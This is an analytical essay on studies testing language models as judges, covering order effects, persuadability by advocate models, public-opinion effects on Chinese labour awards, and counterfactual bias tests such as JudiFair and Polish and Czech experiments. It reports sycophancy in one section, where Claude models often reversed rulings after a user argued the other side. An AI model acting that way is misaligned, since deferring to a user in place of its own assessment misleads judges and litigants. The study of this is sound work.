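Some models had a steady preference for one position. Mistral Small chose the side presented first only 35% of the time, while a small Qwen model chose it 58% of the time. Suttle and Lillis count eight set-ups with a statistically significant preference, although the figures they publish support only seven. Order can also affect a model that has no overall preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning on, chose the first side in 49.6% of trials, but swapping the order changed 27% of its results. The changes went in both directions and cancelled out in the average.

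Every swap also involves a new run, so some of the changed results must come from ordinary variation between runs. To measure this variation, Suttle and Lillis had each model decide the cases repeatedly with no arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its more common answer 97% of the time, so two runs should disagree at most about 6% of the time (2 × 0.03 × 0.97). Swapping the order changed 18% of Claude's results, so the order itself seems to have made a difference.

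The same calculation is less conclusive for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model gave its more common answer 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree in up to about 15% of cases. Swapping the order of the arguments changed 11% of answers, no more than resubmitting the same text might have. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the effect of order goes well beyond instability in almost all the models, but their data establish this for only some of them. Rerunning the original prompts unchanged would have been a better comparison.

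### How persuadable should a judge be?

Courts must hear both sides before deciding. Suttle and Lillis point out that this duty would be pointless if nothing the parties said could change the result. But a judge who always agrees with the more skilful advocate would favour whoever can afford the best lawyer. A good judge is somewhere between these two extremes, though Suttle and Lillis do not claim to know exactly where.

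They measure persuadability, meaning how far a model's decision depends on which advocate argued each side. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so over many trials no advocate should have had better cases than another. If the judge model's decisions did not depend on the advocates, each would win about half the time. For any two advocates, the score is:

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

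Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won against the other, and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the stronger advocate's win rate, in this case 75%. The score ranges from 0, when the two win equally often, to 0.5, when one of them always wins. To get a model's overall score, Suttle and Lillis add up the differences for all six pairings of the four advocates and divide by twice the total number of trials.

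With roughly 100 trials per pairing, as in this experiment, a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04 on average rather than exactly 0, because 100 tosses seldom split evenly.

All 20 set-ups did worse than that. Their overall scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and about 70% of cases. In each model's most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90%. DeepSeek's chat model had the highest figure, and when it was the judge, having the better advocate mattered more than which side of the case a litigant was on.

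The scores depend on the advocates as well as the judge model. If the four advocates were equally good, even a very easily swayed judge model would score near the coin's 0.04, so a court could not compare these scores with results from a different set of advocates.

### Independent judgment or confusion

A low score could mean that a model forms its own view of the law and holds to it, as a good judge would. But the formula gives the same score to a model that cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one and chooses more or less at random, which would disqualify a judge.

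In a further test, Suttle and Lillis first asked each model to decide a case from the facts and the legal question alone. They then gave it the case afresh, with a single argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the side the model had ruled against. A model with a firm view of its own should seldom change its decision, but one that cannot evaluate arguments may simply follow the only argument it has seen.

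| Judge model | Persuadability | Results changed by swapping the order | Decisions changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.103 | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.108 | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.110 | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.089 | 58% | 82% |
| Magistral Small | 0.109 | 38% | 86% |
| DeepSeek chat | 0.185 | 16% | 76% |

The persuadability scores are from trials in which the advocates had not seen the real parties' arguments. The first three models ran at their higher reasoning setting, and GPT-5 nano ran at its lowest. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last two columns because Google had withdrawn the older model.

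GPT-5 nano had the lowest persuadability score of the six models, but this almost certainly reflects confusion rather than independence. It reversed its decision in 82% of cases when given only the opposing argument, and more than half its results depended on the order of the arguments. Claude Sonnet, GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro had similar scores but mostly kept to their decisions, so those decisions probably reflect their own assessments of the cases. The order of the arguments had relatively little effect on DeepSeek's chat model, which suggests that it can identify the stronger argument, but it seems to give very little weight to its own assessment of the case.

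The result depended on how the models received the opposing argument. In a second version of the test, Suttle and Lillis showed each model its own earlier decision, followed by a message from the user arguing for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then changed its decision in 55% of cases, up from 11% in the first version. Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning off, went from 29% to 88%. GPT-5.1 changed its decision less often, falling from 17% to 11%.

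Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude models' behaviour to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training a model to be helpful. A judge who doubts a chatbot's draft and argues against it may well receive a new draft that reaches the opposite result, and could mistake the model's agreement for confirmation.

### Better law or better rhetoric

Whether a judge model's persuadability is a fault depends partly on what persuades it. The decision may improve if GPT-5.1 wins by raising a relevant legal point that GPT-4o missed. But if GPT-5.1 wins because its brief is more smoothly written, the other litigant loses for no legal reason.

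Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the effect of legal content from that of style by having each of two advocate models argue against itself. One version had seen the summary of the real parties' arguments, written by professional lawyers, and the other had not. The model's style should have been much the same in both versions, so any advantage would come mainly from legal content. The better-informed version won more often in all eight match-ups, which covered both advocates and four judge models. Its win rates ranged from 51% to 68%, and only the highest was statistically significant by itself. Suttle and Lillis calculate that the better-informed version would come out ahead in all eight by chance about 0.4% of the time. That figure probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the same two advocates appeared before all four judges and the eight results are therefore not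 independent. Legal content still appears to have had some effect, and a larger one for GPT-4o, the weaker advocate.

In 34 of 40 comparisons, the advocate mattered more in American cases than in Irish ones. Eloquence alone gives no obvious reason for this difference, but models generally know more American law than Irish law, so this may be a second clue that their legal knowledge plays a part. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the differences between countries were statistically significant in only 13 of the 40 comparisons.

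Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the models had, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, as the models consistently did. The models may therefore have responded to something the graduates did not notice or value. However, the graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance, so their judgments are an unreliable standard.

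Some judge models had preferences that look arbitrary. All four Qwen set-ups favoured the advocate who made more separate points, and that advocate won up to 59% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro favoured the advocate who made fewer. A lawyer who knew which model a court used could adjust the number of points in a brief to suit it.

Across all the judge models, arguments that relied mainly on the text of the law did better than those that relied on its purpose. This might be a legal preference, since many human judges share it. Alternatively, advocates might appeal to purpose when the text is against them, and lose because their position is weak.

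Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, so their experiment cannot show whether a good lawyer has more influence over a model than over a court. They regard how much influence is acceptable as a political question about how a justice system should treat people who argue less well. The question matters most for people who represent themselves.

### Public pressure

Judges are supposed to decide cases independently of public opinion. What ordinary people think is sometimes legally relevant, as when Judge Newsom wanted to know how they understand the word "landscaping". But widespread anger about unpaid wages is not evidence of how much a particular employer owes a worker.

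In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues tested whether public anger affects models. They took 10,000 Chinese labour judgments from 2019 to 2021 and removed the judges' reasoning, the outcome and personal details. Five models then decided how much the employer should pay. To measure public opinion, the researchers collected 309,642 comments from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and sorted them by topic. On each topic, 74% to 86% of the comments were negative.

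The models did not read the comments themselves. In a second round, the prompt instead contained statistics on five topics: the number of comments, the share that were negative, the level of user engagement and the average number of replies. Xie and colleagues compared the awards in both rounds with what the courts had ordered:

deviation = (model's award − court's award) / court's award

If a court awarded 10,000 yuan and the model awarded 15,000, the deviation is 0.5. The averages were as follows.

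| Model | Deviation without public opinion | Deviation with public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 0.396 | 0.476 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.518 | 0.784 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.818 | 1.649 |
| Farui-plus | 0.851 | 2.874 |
| ChatGLM-4-9B | 1.263 | 1.460 |

All five models awarded more than the courts did, and the gap widened when the same case was presented differently. For a court award of 10,000 yuan, DeepSeek's average deviation would correspond to an award of 13,960 yuan before the change in presentation and 14,760 after it. Farui-plus, a Chinese model, would go from 18,510 to 38,740, so being built for legal work evidently did not prevent the increase.

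The comparison has a serious problem. In the first round, the prompt told the model to act as a judge who strictly applies labour law and disregards public sentiment. In the second round, Xie and colleagues write, the social media statistics "replaced the original judicial context". The models therefore lost part of their original prompt when they received the statistics, and either change could have raised the awards. A third round with the same prompt and irrelevant figures, such as comment counts for cooking videos, would have helped to separate the two effects.

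The averages also hide wide variation between occupations. For workers in elementary occupations such as cleaning, Farui-plus's deviation rose from 0.37 to 15.68, an award more than 16 times what the courts ordered. For service and sales workers it fell from 4.16 to 0.66, which brought the awards much closer to the real ones. A few cases in which the court awarded very little can dominate such averages, because even a moderate award by the model is many times too large.

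This weakness is worse in another of the paper's measures, which divides the deviation after public opinion by the deviation before it. Dividing by a very small initial error gives a very large ratio, so a model can score worst in the cases where it started out most accurate. For example, if a court awarded 10,000 yuan and the model first suggested 10,010 and then 12,000, the second error would be 200 times the first. Farui-plus averaged 560 on this measure, which does not show that public opinion generally made its errors 560 times larger.

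The results are therefore reasonable evidence that changing the prompt can shift awards a great deal, but much weaker evidence that public anger caused the shift. Courts are also unlikely to put Douyin statistics in a prompt. Xie and colleagues suggest a more realistic way for public anger to affect awards, in which a judge who has absorbed the public mood describes the case to the model in emotional or loaded terms. Their experiment did not test this, which would require pairs of prompts with identical facts, where one calls the employer "the defendant" and the other calls it "a company that cheated its workers".

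## Bias measured by changing one legally irrelevant fact

The labour experiment changed its prompt in more than one way, so it is unclear what raised the awards. A counterfactual pair avoids this problem because its two versions differ in only one stated fact. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) used this method to test 65 extra-legal factors in Chinese criminal cases. By their count, earlier fairness tests of language models had covered at most nine factors.

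### From 1,100 judgments to 177,100 versions

Hu and colleagues built their test set, JudiFair, from 1,100 judgments drawn at random from LEEC, a collection of 15,919 Chinese court documents. More than 40 legal experts had marked facts in the LEEC documents, such as the defendant's sex or level of education, along with the sentence that states each fact, which Hu and colleagues call the trigger sentence.

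They sorted the factors into two kinds. The 25 substantive factors describe the defendant, the victim, and the place, season and time of day of the crime. The 40 procedural factors describe the people and arrangements of the trial. Of these 40, 27 are personal characteristics of the defence lawyer, the prosecutor or the presiding judge, such as age, religion and savings. The other 13 include the level of the court, whether the trial was broadcast online and whether the defendant had asked for a judge to step aside.

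Each factor has at least two possible values. A defendant's gender, for example, can be male, female or non-binary. The 65 factors have 161 values in total, and 1,100 × 161 gives the 177,100 versions in the published description. That figure includes cases the researchers later excluded, so the number of usable versions was presumably somewhat smaller.

To make a version, the researchers searched the file for the trigger sentence and replaced it with a standard one, such as "Defendant is female." Where an exact search failed, a language model looked for the passage and experts reviewed what it found. Chinese judgments don't record facts such as the judge's sexual orientation, so the researchers had to write sentences for these with no counterpart in the original.

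Adding one sentence cannot always change a fact cleanly. If the file describes a burglary on a snowy night in January, adding that the crime took place in summer produces a contradiction. Hu and colleagues instructed the model to follow the new sentence wherever the two conflict, but one version of the pair still contradicts itself. If a model tends to sentence more harshly or more leniently when a file contains a contradiction, the regression will attribute that difference to the season.

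The researchers also removed cases where the changed fact is legally relevant. For occupation and education, they dropped crimes that officials commit in office, such as bribery and embezzlement. For the defendant's age, they dropped cases with defendants under 18 or over 75, and for the victim's age, cases with victims under 18 or over 60, because Chinese law or official sentencing guidance treats those ages differently.

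The exclusions may be incomplete. The researchers list none for the victim's gender, although Chinese criminal law defines rape as an offence against a woman. If the 1,100 judgments include rape cases, making the victim male also changes the crime, and a model that gave a different sentence would be applying the law correctly.

### What the models had to do

The prompt told each model to ignore its identity as an AI and act as a judge proficient in Chinese law. It gave the legal limits of 15 years in prison for a single crime and 25 years for several combined. It also said that any sentencing factor the file did not mention, such as surrender or remorse, did not exist. The model had to answer with only the offence, whether the defendant was guilty, the type of sentence and its length in months. Each version of a case went to the model in a separate session, so the model could not compare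 versions.

Short answers are easy to collect and compare, but they meant that most of the models produced a number without first writing any reasons, whereas a court would usually want a reasoned draft. Writing out the reasons might reduce the effect of an irrelevant fact on a model's answer, or it might supply a justification for that effect. Hu and colleagues did not systematically test other ways of prompting.

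Hu, Xue and colleagues tested 16 models released between January 2024 and January 2025, 15 of them at temperature 0. Most were small or medium-sized, including versions of GLM, Qwen, Gemini Flash, Llama and Mistral. *LLMS on TRIAL* (2026), the version presented at a machine-learning conference, gives the same headline figures, so the evidence still concerns models that are now about two years old. Newer models in the sample did not have fewer biased factors than older ones, and neither did larger models or those from a particular country. Because all 16 were released within about a year, the sample is a poor guide to whether the models of late 2026 are fairer.

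### From pairs to a percentage

The sentences in the 1,100 cases vary enormously, because the crimes do. To see the effect of one small change against that background, the researchers used a fixed-effects regression, which gives every case its own baseline and compares each version only with other versions of the same case. For a factor with two values, the equation is:

ln(sentence + 1) = γ + α × treated + β(case) + error

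The sentence is in months. "Treated" is 0 for the reference version, such as the male defendant, and 1 for the changed version. The term β(case) has a separate value for each case and accounts for everything the versions share, such as the crime, the weapon and the value of the stolen goods. The term γ is the overall constant, and the coefficient α is the average effect of the changed fact. A factor with three values has two such coefficients, one for each value other than the reference.

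The logarithm turns differences in months into proportional differences. Without it, a few very long sentences would dominate the result. The researchers added 1 to each sentence because zero has no logarithm.

Suppose a model gives a thief 12 months and a kidnapper 120 months whether the file says "male" or "female", but gives a robber 60 months if the file says "male" and 54 if it says "female". The regression averages the female-minus-male differences in ln(sentence + 1), which are 0, 0 and ln(55/61), or −0.104. The result is −0.035, so women's sentences are about 3.4% shorter on average. The tenfold difference between the thief's and kidnapper's sentences does not affect this result.

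For GLM-4, a Chinese model, the coefficient for female defendants is −0.028. Raising e to that power gives 0.972, a reduction of about 2.8%. If a man's sentence were 60 months, a woman's would be (60 + 1) × 0.972 − 1 = 58.3 months, which is less than two months shorter.

The estimate is also uncertain. If gender made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about 1.2% of such experiments (p = 0.012). This p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.050 to −0.006, so the reduction on a five-year sentence could range from less than half a month to three months.

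### How many factors would look biased by chance

A p-value of 0.012 is weaker evidence here than it would be from a single test, because the researchers ran 96 tests on each model, one for each of the 161 values except the 65 used as references. They counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.1. At that threshold, a model that ignored all of these facts would still produce about 9.6 significant results by chance, which statisticians call the multiple-testing problem.

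Hu and colleagues therefore asked how likely a model's total was if all its significant results were accidents. With N tests, a threshold of τ and k significant results, the probability of getting at least k by chance is:

p = Σ (from l = k to N) C(N, l) × τ^l × (1 − τ)^(N − l)

C(N, l) is the number of ways to choose l tests from N. The last exponent in the published formula is L − l, but the researchers do not define L. The exponent should be N − l, the number of tests that are not significant. This is evidently a misprint, since the corrected formula reproduces their results. For 12 significant results out of 96, it gives 0.25, the value they report for LFM 40B, a model from the American company Liquid AI.

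At temperature 0, the 15 models had between 12 and 39 biased factors each, with an average of 26. All except LFM 40B, which had 12, had more than chance would plausibly explain. LFM 40B's sentences changed most often when a fact changed, so its low count is weak evidence that it is fair.

The researchers describe the published totals as numbers of biased values, but their breakdown shows that the totals count factors, out of 65. A factor counts once even if two or three of its values are significant. Because some factors have several values that could be significant, about nine of the 65 would be counted by chance. The totals are well above chance whether they count values or factors. For GLM-4, GLM-4 Flash and Llama 3.1, the detailed results list 31 factors each, four or five more than the summary, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

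A more serious doubt is that the formula treats the 96 tests as independent, like tosses of a weighted coin, although they all use the same judgments. If a model could easily give either 36 or 48 months in a certain case, many different small changes to the text may push its answer in the same direction. Related statements may also have related effects, for example when separate tests describe the defendant, the victim and the judge as having no savings.

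Dependence of this kind leaves the expected number of accidents at 9.6 but makes extreme totals more common. If the tests are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √(96 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 2.9. If the average correlation between two tests' results is ρ, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + 95ρ). Even a ρ of 0.1 raises it to 9.5.

Correlation between the tests would matter a great deal for some models. Mistral Small 3 had 23 significant values, which is 4.6 standard deviations above the chance level if the tests are independent but only 1.4 if ρ is 0.1. GLM-4, with 36 in the detailed list, would still be 2.8 standard deviations above chance at that ρ. But a ρ of 0.1 is probably too high, because it would require the estimated effects of two typical factors to have a correlation of about 0.4 or −0.4, which seems strong for pairs such as the victim's religion and the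 time of day. The general finding therefore very likely holds, but the evidence of bias in the models with the fewest biased factors is weaker than the reported p-values of zero suggest.

Hu and colleagues ran several robustness checks, none of which deals with this problem. Two calculate the uncertainty differently, and one leaves out cases filed before 2014, when Chinese courts published their judgments less consistently. Another includes life imprisonment, counted as 400 months, and immediate execution, counted as 600. This check matters because the main regression covers only fixed prison terms, so it would drop a case if the changed fact turned 15 years into life. The totals hardly changed in any of the checks.

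A better test of the total would preserve the dependence between factors. A researcher could toss a coin for each case to decide whether to swap the changed and reference versions, apply that toss to every factor, and then recount the significant results. Repeating this a few thousand times would show how often the total reaches 26 or 36 by chance.

Even a reliable total does not show which individual factors have a real effect. A common precaution is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0005. Only eight of GLM-4's 36 listed p-values fall below that. Four are for the savings of the defendant, the victim, the defence lawyer and the judge, three are for the court's level or location, and one is for the judge being homosexual. The p-value for the gender coefficient of −0.028 does not fall below the threshold.

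### Which facts changed the sentence

The table below covers eight of the changes, at temperature 0. For each change, it shows how many models had a significant effect in each direction, according to the detailed results, and the largest coefficient converted to a percentage.

| Changed fact (and reference) | Models with longer sentences | Models with shorter sentences | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
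| Defendant female (male) | 6 | 3 | 11% longer, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Defendant from an ethnic minority (Han) | 2 | 6 | 13% shorter, Mistral NeMo |
| Defendant has no savings (a million yuan) | 1 | 8 | 12% shorter, Mistral NeMo |
| Defendant registered in another province (local) | 2 | 2 | 2% shorter, Mistral Small 3 |
| High court (primary court) | 11 | 0 | 10% longer, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Defendant's freedom restricted before trial (not restricted) | 8 | 1 | 10% longer, Mistral NeMo |
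| Judge has no savings (a million yuan) | 6 | 3 | 40% shorter, LFM 7B |
| Judge homosexual (heterosexual) | 2 | 7 | 10% longer, Nova Micro |

The level of the court had the most uniform effect, with the same direction in all 11 models. If each direction were equally likely, such agreement would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many judgments may have learned to associate higher courts with long sentences, because those courts usually handle more serious cases. A similar association may explain the effect of pretrial restrictions, since the authorities are more likely to restrict suspects they consider dangerous.

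The models' behavior is also easiest to defend in these two results. A reader who learns that a high court is trying a burglary may reasonably infer that somebody considered it exceptional. A judge should not add months to the sentence for this reason, since the file gives no other sign that the burglary was exceptional, but the model's response is closer to over-interpreting the choice of court than to prejudice.

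In eight of the nine models, the defendant with no savings got the shorter sentence, which is the opposite of the usual worry that courts treat the poor more harshly. The models may treat poverty as an excuse for crime. The effect may instead come from the prompt, which says that anything the file leaves out did not happen. If the file doesn't mention repayment, a thief with a million yuan appears to have kept the victim's money despite being able to repay it, which looks worse than having nothing to repay with. Neither explanation has been tested, and neither would make savings a lawful reason for a longer sentence.

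The direction of gender bias differed between models, sometimes within one family. Qwen2.5 72B gave women sentences about 4% shorter than men's, while Qwen2.5 7B gave them sentences 11% longer. GLM-4 and GLM-4 Flash also had opposite biases. Averaging over all the models would hide most of these differences. A court that switched between these models to save money could reverse which defendants are at a disadvantage without noticing.

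Hu and colleagues report that demographic factors, such as gender and religion, showed much more bias than the others, and that procedural factors showed slightly more than substantive ones. The second difference may mean nothing, since 40% of the tests on procedural factors and 39% of those on substantive factors found a bias across the 15 models. More remarkably, facts about the judge affected the sentence about as readily as facts about the defendant.

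### Do the models copy Chinese courts?

Hu and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that the models' biases tend to mirror those researchers have found among human decision-makers. If the conclusion is correct, it would suggest that the biases come from past judgments.

In their first example, they write that where gender matters, the models generally treat women more leniently, in line with earlier research. But six of the nine models with a listed effect gave women longer sentences. The earlier research they cite is a study of how jurors, not Chinese judges, decided a child sexual abuse case.

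The second example is household registration, or *hukou*, the Chinese system that ties a person's official residence and many public services to a place. Jiang and Kuang (2018) found that Chinese courts punished migrants from the countryside more heavily. Hu and colleagues report that the models tend to do the same, but in their detailed results two models gave longer sentences and two gave shorter ones, and no effect was larger than about 2%. The comparison with the courts is also loose, because JudiFair contrasts local defendants with those from another province, who may come from a city rather than the countryside.

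The ethnicity results fit the conclusion even less well. Hou and Truex (2022) found that minority defendants in Chinese drug cases received longer sentences than comparable defendants from the Han majority, but six of the eight models with an ethnicity effect gave minority defendants sentences that were 6% to 13% shorter.

Models may have picked up some of these biases from past judgments, and the effect of court level is a good candidate, but past judgments cannot explain all of them. Hu and colleagues point out that Chinese judgments do not normally mention anyone's sexual orientation, yet it changed the sentences that several models gave. The models presumably learned such associations from other text, or during the later training that companies use to shape their answers. A developer who removed every biased judgment from the training data might still end up with a biased model.

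### Small averages and large individual effects

Statistical significance indicates how confidently a test can distinguish an effect from zero, not how large the effect is. With about a thousand cases and a separate baseline for each, the regression can detect very small differences. For example, one of GLM-4's significant results is that defendants from another province receive sentences 1% longer, which is about 18 days on a five-year sentence. With four times as many cases, effects half that size would also be significant.

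The number of biased factors is a poor way to rank models because it ignores the size of each effect. Phi 4, from Microsoft, had the most, 39 out of 65, but none of its listed effects reaches 10%. LFM 7B had 26, but one of them was a 40% reduction in the sentence when the presiding judge had no savings, or about two years off a 60-month sentence.

Most of the significant effects in the detailed results are below 10%, and many are below 5%. They are small compared with the models' overall error, as predictions missed the real sentence by more than five years on average. They still matter, because a difference of 1.7 months between men and women adds up to about 140 years in prison over a thousand five-year sentences.

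A small average difference can also hide large changes in a few sentences, and a defendant has more reason to care about the risk of a large change than about the average. GLM-4 gave a different sentence in about 14% of cases when one fact changed, averaged over all the factors. If that share holds for gender, most women received the same sentence as the corresponding men. For the overall average to fall by 2.8%, the remaining sentences would have to fall by about 18% each, or 11 months on a five-year term, if they all moved the same way. Some probably moved the other way, in which case the individual changes were larger.

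JudiFair changes one characteristic at a time, but real people have several of them at once. For Mistral NeMo, the coefficients are 0.078 for a woman, −0.140 for a minority defendant and −0.128 for one without savings. If the effects simply add up, a minority woman without savings would get a sentence about 17% shorter than a Han man with a million yuan. But the model might treat minority women quite differently from what the two separate coefficients suggest, and only versions that change both facts together could show this.

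### Facts that no court file contains

A judge who asks a model for help is unlikely to mention their bank balance or sexual orientation. Real files do not contain this information, so a model's response to it cannot affect real defendants. The response could also be misleading as evidence of bias, because people normally mention a fact only if they think it matters. A model trained on human writing may therefore treat "Judge has no savings" as a hint that the judge's finances are part of the case. The prompt's statement that unmentioned sentencing factors do not exist may make this more likely.

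The design answers part of this objection. Both versions of a pair contain a sentence about the judge's savings, so the oddity of mentioning them cannot explain a difference between the two. The model might still ignore the judge's wealth if nobody mentioned it. The comparison shows how the model responds to the content of an irrelevant statement once somebody has made it.

This result is better evidence that irrelevant text affects the model than that the model discriminates against anyone who appears in court. It still matters, because case files are full of incidental remarks, and a model that takes 40% off a sentence because of one is not safe to use on files that nobody has cleaned. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding pairs of remarks with no social meaning, such as whether the judge drinks tea or coffee. If those changed the sentence as often as remarks about religion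 or sexual orientation did, the problem would be a general sensitivity to irrelevant text.

The objection does not apply to the factors that appear in Chinese judgments. Thirteen of the 65 factors come from the LEEC collection, including the defendant's sex, ethnicity, age and education. A court deciding whether to use a model should give these 13 much more weight than the full set of 65, because most of the 65 describe information the model would never see.

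A court can also run its own test with JustEva, a toolkit published by Hu and colleagues that connects to a model and lets the user add more factors. Courts in Brazil must correct or suspend a tool if they find discriminatory bias, and they could use software like this to check a tool for such bias. They would need to replace the cases, the list of factors and the exclusions, because all three depend on Chinese law. Hu and colleagues intend the toolkit only for auditing models and say it should not replace human decisions in real legal systems.

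### Can one sentence stand for ethnicity or gender?

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor at Yale, questions the reasoning behind all such comparisons in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy disguises himself as a white man and discovers that white people give one another newspapers and bank loans for free. The joke relies on the idea that a person's race can change while everything else about them stays the same.

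The usual account of discrimination depends on the same idea. On this view, a decision is discriminatory if it would have been different for a person of another race who was otherwise identical. Race is then treated like the drug in a medical trial, given to only one of two otherwise identical patients.

Kohler-Hausmann argues that race, unlike a drug, is a category that a society creates by attaching meanings and expectations to people and sorting them into different neighbourhoods, schools, jobs and encounters with the police. Removing all of this to isolate "race itself" removes most of what makes it race, so there is no neutral way to decide what to hold constant. Calling a practice discriminatory requires a view about what the category consists of and which ways of treating its members are wrong, and no experiment can supply that view.

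JudiFair changes a defendant's ethnicity with the sentence "Defendant is from an ethnic minority" and leaves the rest of the file as it was. The sentence doesn't specify which minority, although China officially recognises 55, whose members differ in language, religion, region and relations with the state. A Han man whose file is changed this way still has a Han name, comes from a Han village and has a record that reflects how the police treat Han men, so it is debatable whether the changed file describes anyone who exists.

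Researchers testing for gender bias must decide what to hold constant. Suppose a model gives shorter sentences to defendants who look after small children, and most of those defendants are women. A pair of cases that differ only in the word "male" or "female" will show no effect, because either both mention the children or neither does. Whether the shorter sentences count as favouring women depends on whether childcare is a legitimate reason for leniency or part of what being a woman means in that society. Lawyers disagree about this, and it cannot be settled by regression.

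The method is defensible, at least for language models, even though nobody can change a living person's ethnicity. A model receives only text, and a researcher can change one sentence of that text and nothing else. If the model recommends a longer prison term when the file describes the defendant as female, it has responded to a word that judges are legally required to disregard. A defendant could fairly object to that without settling what gender is.

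A reliable difference between the two versions is good evidence of unequal treatment, but the absence of a difference is weak evidence of equal treatment. A model might ignore the statement that a defendant belongs to a minority and still give a longer sentence to a man with a Uyghur name from a village in Xinjiang. A test that changes only the statement would miss this bias, because the name and the village stay the same in both versions.

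## Whether findings of bias hold across legal systems and test designs

JudiFair covers Chinese criminal cases and uses one kind of cue, a sentence that states the changed fact outright. Other researchers have tested models on other countries' law and have conveyed a person's group through a name, birthplace, photograph or way of writing. Most found some difference between groups, but which group fares better often depends on the model, case or cue.

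### One Polish theft

*Bias or Justice?* (Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka, 2025) tested language models on indictments, written in Polish, that described the same petty crime but varied the defendant. The defendant had stolen a smartphone from a shop, and security staff caught the defendant about 50 metres away. The shop got the phone back intact, and the defendant confessed to taking it for lack of money. Each of the three experiments used 50 to 100 indictments. The first two tested Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 9B, and the third tested only Mixtral. The models could give their verdicts in any form.

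In the first experiment, only the defendant's name and gender changed. The table gives average lengths in months. The suspended figure is presumably how long the prison term was suspended, since it is much longer than the term.

| Model | Prison, women | Prison, men | p | Suspended, women | Suspended, men | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 6.58 | 8.86 | 0.098 | 26.40 | 25.33 | 0.899 |
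| Llama | 5.85 | 6.00 | 0.182 | 20.85 | 23.36 | 0.012 |
| Gemma | 4.48 | 4.97 | 0.669 | 14.76 | 16.30 | 0.953 |

All three models gave men longer prison terms, but only one of the six differences, Llama's in the suspended period, is significant at the 5% level. If gender made no difference and the six tests were independent, at least one p-value as low as Llama's would still occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence of gender bias is weak.

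Mixtral's sentences for men ranged from 0 to 40 months for the same theft, so its gender gap of 2.3 months is small by comparison. The choice of model affected sentence length more than the defendant's gender did. Mixtral's average prison term for men was 78% longer than Gemma's.

A second experiment changed the defendants' birthplace from Warsaw to cities in the Middle East and Africa but kept their Warsaw residence, education and job the same. The foreign-born defendants fared better. Gemma gave women born abroad 2.4 months on average, against 4.5 months for women born in Warsaw (p = 0.006). Llama gave men born abroad a suspended period of 16.6 months, against 23.4 months for men born in Warsaw (p rounds to zero).

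Struniawski and colleagues write that the disparities they found strongly match those in the legal literature. This seems wrong for birthplace, because the research they cite found harsher treatment of Black and Hispanic defendants in the United States. The leniency in their birthplace results is closer to JudiFair's results for ethnic minorities.

Mixtral's birthplace results are best ignored. They are almost identical to Llama's, and they give an average prison term of 6.00 months for men born in Warsaw, while the gender experiment gives 8.86 months for the same group. The most likely explanation is a copying error.

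In the third experiment, Mixtral gave law graduates 5.3 months and defendants with a technical secondary education 8.0 months (p = 0.011). But the defendants' jobs and wages changed along with their education, so these were not true counterfactual pairs. All three experiments also concern the same theft, and a model might well behave differently in a fraud or assault case.

### Custody, bail and immigration

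In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) asked four models how to divide children's time between divorcing parents under Czech law. One version of the case called the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent1 and Parent2. Each prompt added one damaging fact about one parent, such as heavy drinking, violence towards the other parent or moving the children to Prague without consent. They ran each combination 20 times and collected 2,494 usable answers.

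The table shows the average share of the children's time that went to the parent with the damaging fact.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Extra gap with names (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 31.7% | 34.5% | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 32.8% | 31.8% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 27.3% | 30.2% | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 38.5% | 41.6% | −0.1 |

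The last column is Eve's lead over Adam minus Parent2's lead over Parent1. The subtraction is needed because the parents differ in more than gender. Eve, like Parent2, took parental leave and earns less, and a model could reasonably give more time to the parent who did more of the caring. After the subtraction, three models still favour the mother and Llama favours neither parent. The neutral version may also hint at gender, since a reader might assume the parent who took leave is the mother. If so, the true effect of gender could be larger.

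Haiku's result needs checking before anyone relies on it. When Eve had repeatedly harmed the children physically, Haiku gave her 67% of their time on average, compared with 8% for Adam and 3% for Parent2 when they had done the same. When Eve had been violent towards Adam, she received 68%, compared with 30% for Parent2 in the equivalent case. Taken at face value, these shares would show very strong bias. However, 68% is also roughly what the other parent should have received, so Haiku may sometimes have listed the two shares in the opposite order to the one the researchers' program expected. The researchers generally kept only the extracted numbers, not the full answers, so this is hard to rule out.

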